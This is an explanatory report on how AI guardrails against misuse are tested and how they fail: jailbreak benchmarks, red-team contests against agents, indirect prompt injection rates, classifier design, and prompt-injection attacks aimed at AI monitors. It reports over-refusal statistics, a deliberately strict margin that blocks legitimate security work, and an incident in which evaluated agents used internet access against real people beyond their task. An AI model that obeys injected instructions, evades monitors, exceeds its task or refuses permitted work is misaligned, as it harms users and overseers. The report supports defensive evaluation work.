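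*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, makes seven recommendations for avoiding this. Developers would report results on shared benchmarks, with false positive rates and a breakdown by type of biological risk. They would also report in a standard way how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and what the model can do once they have. Requirements would tighten as models become more useful for biological harm, and developers would explain how they reassess their safeguards after new findings. Vetted scientists would get fuller access, with extra oversight to make up for the looser restrictions.

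The recommendation with the most obvious use in defence is to judge safeguards separately for each major deployment, not once per model. A company may run input and output classifiers on its public service, then supply the same model without them for a closed network. Test results from the public service would provide little evidence about the safety of the closed copy. GovAI also sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine access controls, model safeguards and monitoring into one rating against a given type of attacker. A single rating would be convenient for buyers, but a strong result on one layer could hide a weak result on another unless the rating appeared alongside the results for each layer.

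*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish et al., 2025) presents a draft of a shared jailbreak benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. A grading model first measures how often the tested model gives acceptable answers to 1,200 prompts in twelve categories of harm. A program then rewrites every prompt using each of a set of known jailbreak tactics, and the same grading model judges the new answers. The Resilience Gap is the drop in the share of acceptable answers. Across 39 text models, the share fell from about 80% to 60%, a gap of 20 percentage points.

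The gap between a model's scores without and under attack isolates the effect of the attack, which a plain success rate does not. But a model that scores badly from the start has fewer points to lose, so a small gap is a good sign only if the starting score was high. The average gap also depends on which tactics are tested. Goel and colleagues found that two tactics did much of the damage and the weakest did almost none, and a real attacker would use the two that work. They state that the benchmark does not assess risk, since one success may be all an attacker needs.

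The grading model also makes errors. Goel and colleagues used the attack tactics to alter a set of 921 items with known answers. On this set, the grader missed 17% of violations and wrongly flagged 30% of acceptable answers. In the main test, it flagged about 40% of answers to attack prompts. If its error rates were the same there, only about 19% of those answers would be actual violations. Its error rates must be different on unaltered prompts, because it flagged just 20% of those answers and the same rates would have led it to flag at least 30%. Some of the 20-point gap between attack and unaltered prompts may therefore come from the grader making more mistakes on attack prompts. MLCommons itself considers the error rates unsuitable for high-stakes decisions, and the draft covers only single exchanges in English.

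Scale AI's *FORTRESS* is closer to defence concerns, with more than 1,010 expert-written hostile prompts on three subjects: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons; political violence and terrorism; and criminal and financial activity. Each prompt has its own four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the answer would help someone do harm. Three models act as judges, and the risk score is the percentage of questions to which most of them answer yes, averaged across prompts. A score of 15 could mean that a model gave full help on 15% of prompts or a little help on nearly all of them, and the first would usually be worse.

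Each hostile prompt has a harmless counterpart on a similar subject, such as a request for the history of a crime instead of a plan to repeat it. A model's over-refusal score is the share of harmless prompts it refuses. This helps identify models that achieve a low risk score by refusing too much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, has a risk score of 13 but refused 21% of the harmless prompts, while OpenAI's o3 scored 16 and refused 7%. Among current models, GPT-6.2 Astra has a risk score of 13.4 and Claude Fable 5.2 has 15.6, but their margins of error overlap, so that difference is not a good basis for choosing between them.

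In FORTRESS, Scale AI gives a hostile prompt a harm score of zero if the provider's filter blocks it before the model can answer, but does not count a blocked harmless prompt as a refusal. A provider whose filter blocked everything would therefore get a perfect zero for both harm and over-refusal. Filter blocks are not rare in sensitive fields. In *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a set of 107 biology tasks for agents, provider filters blocked more requests than the models refused in most of the configurations tested. Systems that turned down more dangerous tasks also turned down more routine ones. *RefusalBench* (2026), another test on biology prompts, counts filter blocks as refusals, so its figures and Scale AI's over-refusal scores measure different things. The *RefusalBench* rule is more realistic for the user, who gets no answer either way.

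The language of a prompt can also affect results. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) pairs English and Korean versions of its prompts, and American and Korean settings, so that testers can separate the effect of language from that of setting. A force that works in Korean needs test results in that language. All of these benchmarks use prompts written in advance, so they have the limits of any static test.

### Questions to ask about a published figure

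The maintenance office can now go back to the vendor and ask what lies behind the 99%.

- Who attacked, and did they want to succeed? Clymer and colleagues would hire testers with a record of breaking safeguards, pay them a bonus for success and exclude anyone with shares in the developer. Employees who are hoping for a product launch have a reason to stop early.
- How long did they have, and how many attempts did they make? This matters most when the vendor reports no successes at all. After 300 independent attempts without a success, a true rate of 1% is still just about plausible, and at that rate a persistent attacker will probably get through.
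- What did they know, and could the vendor learn from them? Testers should know at least as much about the safeguards as the expected attacker will. If the vendor trained the filter on the testers' own attacks and then tested it on the same attacks, the result says little about new ones.
- Which layers were running? SecureBio tests models as close as possible to the form in which people will use them, and also asks for versions without safety filters or safety training. The first result describes the product, and the second shows what an attacker gains if the safeguards fail.
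- What did the same settings cost legitimate users? Most classifiers have an adjustable threshold, so a vendor can measure attacks at a strict setting and false positives at a lenient one. The office needs both figures from one setting, measured on its own parts orders.

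## How guardrails have held up against skilled attackers

The maintenance office could not afford tests large enough to answer those questions. But several organisations have run such tests on large commercial models, and the vendor probably builds its product on one of those models.

Defences that exist mainly in research papers have a poor record. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of twelve published defences, although most of the defences' developers had measured success rates near zero. Companies that sell access to a model can add more layers of defence and repair them after each failure, and their systems have done better, though results vary widely.

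### Expert testers working with developers

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced models. To test safeguards, the institute's experts work with AI companies and try to get past the models' trained refusals and, on some systems, monitors that check conversations as they happen. They have found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested, and the answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of similar models without safeguards.

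Bypassing safeguards has become harder in at least one field. The institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, with requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and use a publicly known weakness in the earlier system. The later system took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. Once developed, the two attacks worked about equally well.

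Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and biology is among the most heavily defended subjects. Seven hours is also less than a working day for one specialist, a negligible expense for an intelligence service. The safeguards may still be a real obstacle to a novice, who AISI believes would take far longer.

Protection varied by provider, subject and type of access. Some very recent systems could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, while others took specialists many hours. The same model was often much easier to jailbreak outside biology, and some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. AISI attributes most of the difference between systems to how much work the company put into its defences. Buyers need results for their own subject, because a model's resistance to questions about biological viruses is weak evidence that it will refuse to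 help someone break into a payroll system.

Open-weight models did worst. Attackers can remove their safeguards, and the developer cannot fix copies already on other people's machines. Even when a model's refusals are left in place, they can offer little protection. In May 2026 FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on weapons, cyber attacks and terrorism. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that low-skill attackers succeeded 98–100% of the time in every field, and that a jailbreak published for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged.

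### Open competitions against agents

A few experts may share the same habits, so some testers invite the public to attack. The security company Gray Swan has run prize competitions since September 2024. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, describes the first one, which was mostly about chatbots, in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). He says contestants broke some Chinese open-source models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants could usually break those too within about a day.

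*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the largest published competition on agents, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with AISI among the sponsors. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by attacking 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, such as handling medical records or shopping for a customer. Each agent had a written policy and simulated tools, and the attacker had to make it break the policy by leaking private data, pursuing a forbidden aim, producing banned content or taking a banned action. Automated judges scored the attempts, and contestants could appeal to human experts. Of the 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 succeeded.

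Every model failed repeatedly on every kind of violation. Attackers succeeded in 5.7% of sessions when they typed to the agent themselves and in 27.1% when they planted instructions in material that it read. For banned actions, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. These averages cover different scenarios, so they don't allow a clean comparison of the two methods. They do suggest that the maintenance office should worry more about instructions planted in the supplier's notice than about what the sergeant types.

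The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. A single attack per scenario produced violations in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and with ten attacks most models approached 100%. These figures roughly describe what an attacker with access to a good collection of attacks could achieve. An attacker starting from nothing would do worse, because the organisers had kept only attacks that had already worked.

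The competition tested prompt-level guardrails, but an operator can also have other layers of protection. In one example, an assistant opened another patient's medical records at a user's request. A permission check in the records system could have prevented this.

A follow-up competition focused on prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply didn't reveal the attack. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini in all 37.

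Unlike a hostile supplier, the participants could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. That claim is too strong, since better attackers might have succeeded more often under the same conditions. The number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts for nearly every model, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

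The researchers also tested whether attacks that had succeeded against one model would work on others. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. A vendor who tests its product with attacks collected from weak models will therefore overestimate the product's security.

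The capability of a model has been only weakly related to its robustness against attack. AISI compared each model's robustness to the attacks from the 2025 competition with its score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and found an R² of 0.097. Differences in capability therefore account statistically for about a tenth of the differences in robustness. In the successor competition, the correlation between capability and attack success was −0.31, which is nearly the same strength (R² = 0.096) and was not statistically significant.

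Buyers cannot infer a model's security from its general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar GPQA scores, but attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Within the Claude family, however, the more capable models resisted attacks better, and thirteen models are too few to rule out a considerably stronger link between ability and security than the one observed.

### What it costs to try known techniques

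Competition results depend on who takes part. FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard of July 2026 instead ran a fixed set of 1,500 combinations of mostly public attack techniques against four leading models. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random, and one experienced red-team member chose the other 500. The tests targeted the companies' hosted services, including any filters and monitors around the model, and every test was a plain conversation without tools. A combination counted as universal if it reached the 75% success rate mentioned earlier in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

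| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert choices | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The counts in the table come from Timm and colleagues. The $14,000 comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* and is a statistical lower bound for one kind of search. A little expertise made a large difference on Grok, where about 6% of the random combinations worked, compared with 77% of the expert's. Timm and colleagues found that the two sets did well and badly in the same fields, so the expert was mostly exploiting weaknesses that the random combinations had already exposed.

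Biology was again the exception. The expert's choices produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the previous version, Grok 4.3, but none for Grok 4.5, while every other field stayed about as bad or got worse. This looks like the result of deliberate work on biology, but the biology counts are probably too low, because human checks showed that the automated graders missed about a third of the real jailbreaks in that field. If they had missed them evenly, even a jailbreak that worked on every request would have scored about 67%, below the 75% bar. Ten cleared the bar on Grok 4.3, so the errors cannot have been even.

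FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the results. It requires that no known or easily discovered jailbreak built from this set of techniques can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyber attacks. Timm and colleagues say developers can meet the standard with publicly described defences that competitors already use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests making it a condition for public-sector purchases. The standard would work well there for ruling products out, since a product that fails has a weakness others have already fixed.

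Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because the test is static. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods because of their cost, but note that these can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI told The Cognitive Revolution that a determined expert could still break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in weeks. The test also involved only conversations, so it provides no evidence about hostile documents.

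### Results for newer models

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers several newer successors and competitors to the four models in the July test. It uses a private set of jailbreak attempts and reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026, attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% on Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker asking about biological weapons would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts on Astra or 11 on Neon.

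These figures are consistent with FAR.AI's counts of zero universal jailbreaks for an earlier OpenAI model. Gray Swan counts any single break, whereas a universal jailbreak has to work on most of the requests in a field. A single break is enough for someone with one question, but someone working through a long project needs a jailbreak that works reliably.

In Gray Swan's public competition of 16 to 27 November, attack success rates varied similarly across 24 models, from 0.3% of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The scenarios change between competitions, so the difference between one year's rates and another's doesn't measure progress.

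Fredrikson told Kahn that companies have made their models substantially more robust since 2024, and that fewer people now have both the skill and the will to attack them, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical knowledge. A falling success rate could reflect either change. Larger prizes may help show which one is responsible. A prompt-injection contest in autumn 2026 offered $300,000, compared with $40,000 for the successor competition. Fredrikson is chief executive of a company that sells security testing, which is a reason to prefer the company's published counts to Fredrikson's impressions.

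Another index, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026), combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The combined score rewards models for both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so the adversarial result alone is more useful to a buyer worried about attackers.

### The argument that no guardrail can be perfect

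Testers have broken every kind of system described here, though some were harder to break than others. Some researchers argue that such failures are unavoidable. Apostol Vassilev, first author of the NIST taxonomy, offers a mathematical proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025).

1. Users can write prompts of any length, so there are infinitely many possible prompts.
2. The operator's policy forbids infinitely many of them, because a forbidden prompt can always be made longer and remain forbidden.
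3. A guardrail is a checker, meaning a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it.
4. For any checker, there are true statements about forbidden prompts that it can never verify.
5. Therefore some adversarial prompts will get past any policy.

The fourth step adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that no fixed set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. It uses the statement "every program that prints this prompt is longer than n", where n is a large number. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each prints at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. If the checker could verify the statement for one of them, a program could search through prompts and proofs until it found a verified case, then print that prompt. This program needs only a fixed portion and the number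 n, which takes about log₂ n bits, so it is shorter than n when n is large. But the verified statement says that no program that short can print the prompt. This contradiction shows that the checker cannot verify the statement for any prompt.

The fifth step does not follow from this. The truths that the checker cannot prove concern the length of computer programs, which a guardrail does not need to know. If the policy were to block every prompt containing the word "quantity", a simple filter would enforce it perfectly without proving anything about program lengths. The proof itself assumes some way of identifying the forbidden prompts, since its search program goes through them one by one. Vassilev extends the theorem to real systems, which limit the length of a prompt, and correctly points out that nobody has the resources to test every prompt that fits. But this is only a practical limit,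 because the number of prompts is finite and a complete list of the forbidden ones would in principle be a perfect guardrail.

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) consider a guard that reads each output of a model and always either blocks it or passes it. They prove that if the model can produce any finite text, a guard that makes no mistakes exists if and only if the policy is decidable, which means that some program can correctly sort every possible text into forbidden and permitted.

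If such a sorting program exists, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, anyone with a perfect guard could build the sorting program, which would take any text, search for a prompt that makes the model produce it, and then use the guard's verdict.

Some sensible policies are undecidable. One example is a rule that the model must never write a program that deletes a file when run. If a command to delete a file is added to the end of a program that deletes nothing, the new program breaks the rule exactly when the original finishes. A perfect guard could therefore determine whether any program finishes or runs for ever, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. Under such a policy, every guard misjudges infinitely many outputs, and a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs.

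A guard can misjudge infinitely many texts and still rarely make a mistake. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error, so the misjudged texts could be ones that no model will produce in practice. The theorem also allows perfect enforcement in some cases. A guard can enforce a list of banned phrases exactly, and a monitor can enforce a ban on certain actions exactly if it sees each action before the program takes it and can stop it. A guard cannot always tell in advance whether a program will delete a file, but the operating system can refuse the deletion when the program attempts it.

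Limiting the length of outputs also makes perfect filtering possible in principle, though it might take an absurd amount of computation. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues, on assumptions from cryptography, that filtering can be computationally intractable. Like the other proofs, this one concerns the worst case. Only tests can show how often a particular filter fails against a particular attacker.

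Amer and colleagues advise against requiring that a system never produce something defined by its meaning or effect. The buyer should instead state the error rate it will tolerate for a given use and a given adversary. The maintenance office could set such a rate for misleading answers about parts. It can still make its rule about quantities absolute, because a database can enforce that rule exactly.

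### What delay is worth

Vassilev's proof that some prompts can beat guardrails gives attackers no method for finding them, and a prompt that beat the old rules may fail against updated ones. Vassilev therefore does not conclude that guardrails are useless but recommends that defenders keep searching for such prompts and updating their policies.

Gleave worked on adversarial attacks for a decade, and for most of that time he believed the problem was unsolvable. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he now thinks defenders have the advantage in one area, stopping models from giving detailed help with harmful requests over a long exchange. To get such help, an attacker must keep the model cooperating for thousands of words without a monitor detecting the topic. This argument is persuasive when the attacker wants help building a weapon, but it doesn't extend to a false delivery date, which takes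 a single tool call that looks like all the others.

AISI argues that safeguards give society time to adapt. The cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly, so sooner or later someone will offer that ability without safeguards. Strong defences on the most capable and widely used systems postpone that moment. AISI calls this time an "adaptation buffer". It starts when defenders know of or anticipate a dangerous capability and ends when malicious people can make practical use of it. In the meantime, governments can make rules, and others can put the capability to good use or prepare for its misuse.

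How long guardrails can delay an attacker depends on the weakest system the attacker can reach. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that someone refused by one model will probably try several others, and in July 2026 two of the four leading models cost less than $300 to break. Even if every large company's guardrails matched the best, open-weight models would catch up with the leading closed models. In late 2025 AISI estimated that they were four to eight months behind. A few months may be enough to warn the likely targets of a new kind of attack, but Gleave points out that some hospitals take more than a year to install software patches.

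The maintenance office is in a different position because its attacker wants something from this particular system and cannot switch to a weaker one. Delay protects the office if it lasts until the secret no longer matters, or long enough for somebody to notice the attempts. Seven hours might be enough to protect tomorrow morning's delivery schedule. But an aircraft design has to stay secret for decades, so a safeguard that takes an expert weeks to break would do little to protect a design kept within the agent's reach.

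## Watching a model's inputs and outputs with classifiers

Trained refusals alone do little to delay a skilled attacker. Anthropic measured this while developing classifiers to guard its Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested several versions of one system on a sample of prompts written by paid attackers. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer 16% of the time, and a model trained to refuse did so 14% of the time. Adding a classifier on the input cut the rate to 2%, and adding a second on the output cut it to 0.5%. The comparison slightly understates the effect of trained refusals because the attackers had already reworded their questions to look innocent, but real attackers do that too.

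### From a written policy to a blocked answer

The developer of a classifier first writes down what it should block. Anthropic calls this policy a constitution, and it lists permitted subjects as well as forbidden ones. The constitution on chemical weapons lists purifying restricted chemicals as forbidden and explaining high-school chemistry as permitted. Sharma and colleagues consider the permitted list essential because it keeps the classifier from blocking too many harmless requests on related subjects. The maintenance office might permit questions about a part's weight and price but forbid questions about where the aircraft that use it are based.

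Next, the developer needs labelled examples. Sharma and colleagues used a language model without safety training to write questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. They translated and paraphrased these examples, combined them with known jailbreaks and used a model to generate new attacks. They also added ordinary harmless text from contractors. Because a model writes most of the examples, the developer can respond to a new threat by editing the policy and generating new examples.

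The developer then trains two classifiers, which are themselves language models. The input classifier scores the user's whole prompt. The output classifier has less to go on, because users see an answer while the model is still writing it. After every token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Call this estimate p_t after t tokens. Early in training, the developer compares each p_t with the correct label for the complete answer. As training goes on, Sharma and colleagues gradually replace p_t with the highest estimate so far,

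max(p₁, p₂, …, p_t),

because this matches how the finished system works. Once a single estimate crosses the threshold, the system stops the answer, and low estimates on later words could not reverse that.

A lower threshold catches more attacks but also stops more honest users. Sharma and colleagues first set the false positive rates they would accept, then looked for the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits.

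The operator decides what happens when a classifier's score is too high. The system can block the request, warn the user, pass the request to a weaker model or log it for someone to read later. The operator can use one classifier for several of these responses, for example by logging everything that scores above a low threshold and blocking only what scores above a high one.

The surrounding software has to carry out the classifier's decision correctly. During Anthropic's tests, the classifier flagged the answers one attacker obtained, but a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after each flag, so the attacker seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Testers should therefore attack the complete installed system, since testing the classifier alone would have missed this error.

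### Two generations of tests

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the first version of its classifiers, and about 183 actively took part. It offered them up to $15,000 per jailbreak for getting detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody submitted a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the classifiers also blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have sold the system.

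A later version had smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted subjects. It added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on ordinary traffic and 23.7% to the compute needed to produce answers. On automated tests it blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. However, this version covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the broader policy, the false positive rate was about 1.74%. The human attackers had never targeted the improved classifiers, so the 3,000 hours of human attacks and the 0.38% describe different systems.

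In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) described a weakness in this design. Each classifier saw only one side of the exchange, and attackers had learned to make each side look harmless on its own. These attacks often made the model less useful. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science test from 74% to 49% and 32%, so an attacker who got an answer could not rely on it. Cunningham and colleagues still expected attackers to find versions that harmed the model's performance less.

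Their first remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It used 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers. They then screened exchanges with a classifier that needs less compute, and sent only the suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. The screening classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying anyone, because its alarms only trigger a second check.

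In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal activity. The model computes that activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe and the external classifier were also less likely to make the same mistakes than two external classifiers were, which makes the combination stronger.

| System | High-risk bypasses found | Attempts | Ordinary requests refused | Computing cost (older pair = 100) |
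|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the final version and found one high-risk bypass, meaning an attack that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions. That bypass took 30 hours to find. No attack got answers to all eight.

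The saving in computation is clear, but the gain in security is less certain. If high-risk bypasses had been as frequent as with the older pair, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four, so finding only one could be luck. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort. AISI likewise broke every system it tested.

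Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate in December 2025 by running the final version in "shadow" mode on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the classifier scored requests but did not block them. Any operator can do the same. The maintenance office could run a vendor's filter this way for a month and count how many of its own parts orders the filter would have stopped. The office should not rely on Anthropic's average, because Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

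### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

Few people have a legitimate need to know how to purify a nerve agent, but in computer security, attackers and defenders often make the same requests. A policy based on subject matter alone therefore cannot separate them. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic published a policy that sorts security requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
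|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, removing stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits a flaw, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can better confirm who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly reachable systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
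| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, reading logs, responding to an intrusion, taking malware apart | Allow |

Finding flaws appears in two rows because its danger depends on whether other models can find the same flaws. Anthropic wants defenders to use Fable to find and fix flaws that many models can find. But if only Fable can find a flaw, an attacker who jailbreaks Fable would gain something other models can't provide.

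Blocks in the third category, and any in the fourth, come mostly from what Anthropic calls the safety margin. Classifiers sometimes miss dangerous requests, so Anthropic deliberately sets them to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless. A request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and expected users to find it frustrating.

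Anthropic explains that when the system blocks a biology request, it sends the request to a less capable model. Honest users still get an answer, though a weaker one, and attackers get nothing that the weaker model would not have provided anyway.

The Hacker News (2026) reports two tests of the security classifiers. In Anthropic's own test, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive tasks. In an outside partner's test, the model complied with no harmful single-turn requests, even when the partner used 30 public jailbreak techniques. These are good results, but neither test involved an adaptive attacker, because Anthropic did not try to evade the classifiers and the partner used known techniques.

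The margin disrupts defenders' daily work. A practitioner told SecurityBrief US that Anthropic had reported a false positive rate of roughly 5% for Fable 5, but that legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards much more often in the practitioner's testing. Requests that mentioned routine terms such as CVEs, the catalogue entries for publicly known flaws, frequently went to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead. SC Media found similar public complaints from security researchers and quotes Anthropic's admission that the safeguards are "still stricter than would be ideal".

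For a military team that protects networks, the most serious loss is in the second category. The team has to try to break into its own systems to find their weaknesses, and it cannot use Fable 5 for much of that work. Its opponents may have an open-weight model, or one of their own, without that restriction.

A wide margin makes more sense for a public service, which knows little about its users, than for a ministry that knows who its analysts are. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* describes Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as Fable 5, with restricted access and fewer safeguards in some areas. A ministry with such access can check identities and authorisations itself and use looser classifiers, but it then takes on the risk from insiders, which the vendor's classifiers had partly covered.

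### A hundred attacks among a million requests

Even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than reviewers can check. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. If its classifier detects 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones, it raises 95 true alarms and about 5,000 false alarms a day.

If d is the detection rate, f the false positive rate, m the number of malicious requests and h the number of harmless ones, the share of alarms that are true is

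dm / (dm + fh).

Here, only 95 of about 5,095 alarms, or 1.9%, come from attacks. This is the base-rate problem. When attacks are rare, even a small error rate on harmless requests produces more false alarms than real ones.

If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the service needs about 53 reviewers working eight hours a day, and each will see roughly two real attacks per shift. Another five attacks a day raise no alarm. After dismissing fifty harmless requests in a row, a reviewer may well dismiss the next one without reading it properly.

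Raising the detection rate to 99% hardly reduces the burden, because it catches four more attacks but leaves all 5,000 false alarms. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% leaves 500 false alarms, so about one alarm in six is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 10,500.

A second classifier can filter the alarms before people see them. If it passes on 90% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones, reviewers receive about 86 real attacks and 100 false alarms, which a small team could handle. But the second classifier would also discard nine or ten real attacks, and it can remove that many false alarms only if it does not make the same mistakes as the first.

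Reviewers can also group alarms by user. Suppose the million requests come from 100,000 people who make ten each. If false alarms fell at random, only one or two people a day would set off three or more, so an account with three alarms would deserve a close look. In practice, a toxicologist or malware analyst may set off false alarms all day, so reviewers need to know each user's job. That is easier to find out inside a ministry than on a public service.

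With 200 requests a day and the same classifier, the maintenance office would get only about one false alarm a day, which anyone could check. But if a real attack came once a year, the person checking would see about 365 false alarms for each real one, and might stop reading them. The office could test for this by occasionally planting a fake attack.

### Blocking now or reviewing later

An operator who cannot tolerate many wrong blocks can let doubtful requests through and review them afterwards. The reviewer, either a person or a slower and more capable model, can read the whole session and compare it with the same user's earlier ones. A false alarm then takes a few minutes of the reviewer's time but does not interrupt the user's work. Review also reveals less to attackers, who learn from an immediate block that their attempt has failed and that they need to change something.

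Anthropic uses review as a separate layer behind Fable 5's classifiers. According to Forrester, the company retains data for 30 days to catch new kinds of attack and abuse spread over many requests. The retained data also helps it reduce false positives.

Review comes too late to prevent the first harm. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute responded by pausing its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightening controls on internet access and adding monitoring while evaluations run. Logs can help explain such an incident, but only a monitor or restriction that works during the run can stop it.

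An operator can choose between blocking a suspicious output immediately and reviewing it later by asking whether the harm could be undone. If a wrong delivery date takes three days to cause trouble, the maintenance office can let the change through and review it the same afternoon. A leak of an aircraft's location can't be undone once an outsider has read it, so the classifier should block a suspected leak immediately, even if this causes more false alarms.

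An intelligence service that obtained a month of a defence ministry's prompts would learn what the ministry is working on, so records kept for review need the same protection as the documents the prompts draw on. The ministry must also decide whether the vendor may hold the records. On a closed network the vendor cannot review anything, so the ministry has to supply the reviewers.

### Harm that no single message reveals

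Some attacks contain no single message that a classifier could recognise as harmful. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that output guardrails assume harm is visible in a single prompt or response, but an agent can cause harm through a sequence of steps that each look harmless. Suppose the sergeant asks over several weeks which bases have ordered a certain engine part, when the orders will arrive and how many spares are left. Any clerk might ask each of these questions, but together the answers could reveal which squadron cannot fly.

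An exchange classifier can catch such a pattern within one conversation if its training examples included similar ones. It cannot connect questions that the sergeant asks in separate sessions. Reviewing a user's full history might connect them, but somebody first has to think of which combination would be dangerous. Limiting the records that the sergeant's account can reach is more reliable.

Zhuo and colleagues conclude that developers should build AI agents capable of attack, so that defenders can predict what attackers will do. They do not measure how often guardrails miss attacks spread over many steps, but the users in the Cisco Talos logs who split their tasks across many requests were already exploiting this weakness.

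### Attacks on the monitor

A classifier has to read the attacker's text to judge it, so the attacker can target the classifier itself with prompt injection. WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker*, a September 2026 article from the security company ESET, mentions malicious software packages that contained instructions for any AI scanner to disregard the malicious code and report the package as clean.

An operator can reduce this risk by showing the monitor less of the attacker's text. A monitor for the parts agent could receive each proposed database change without the supplier's notice that prompted it. Instructions in the notice would then not reach the monitor directly, though an attacker might still influence the contents of the proposed change. However, the monitor could no longer detect that the new date differs from the one in the notice.

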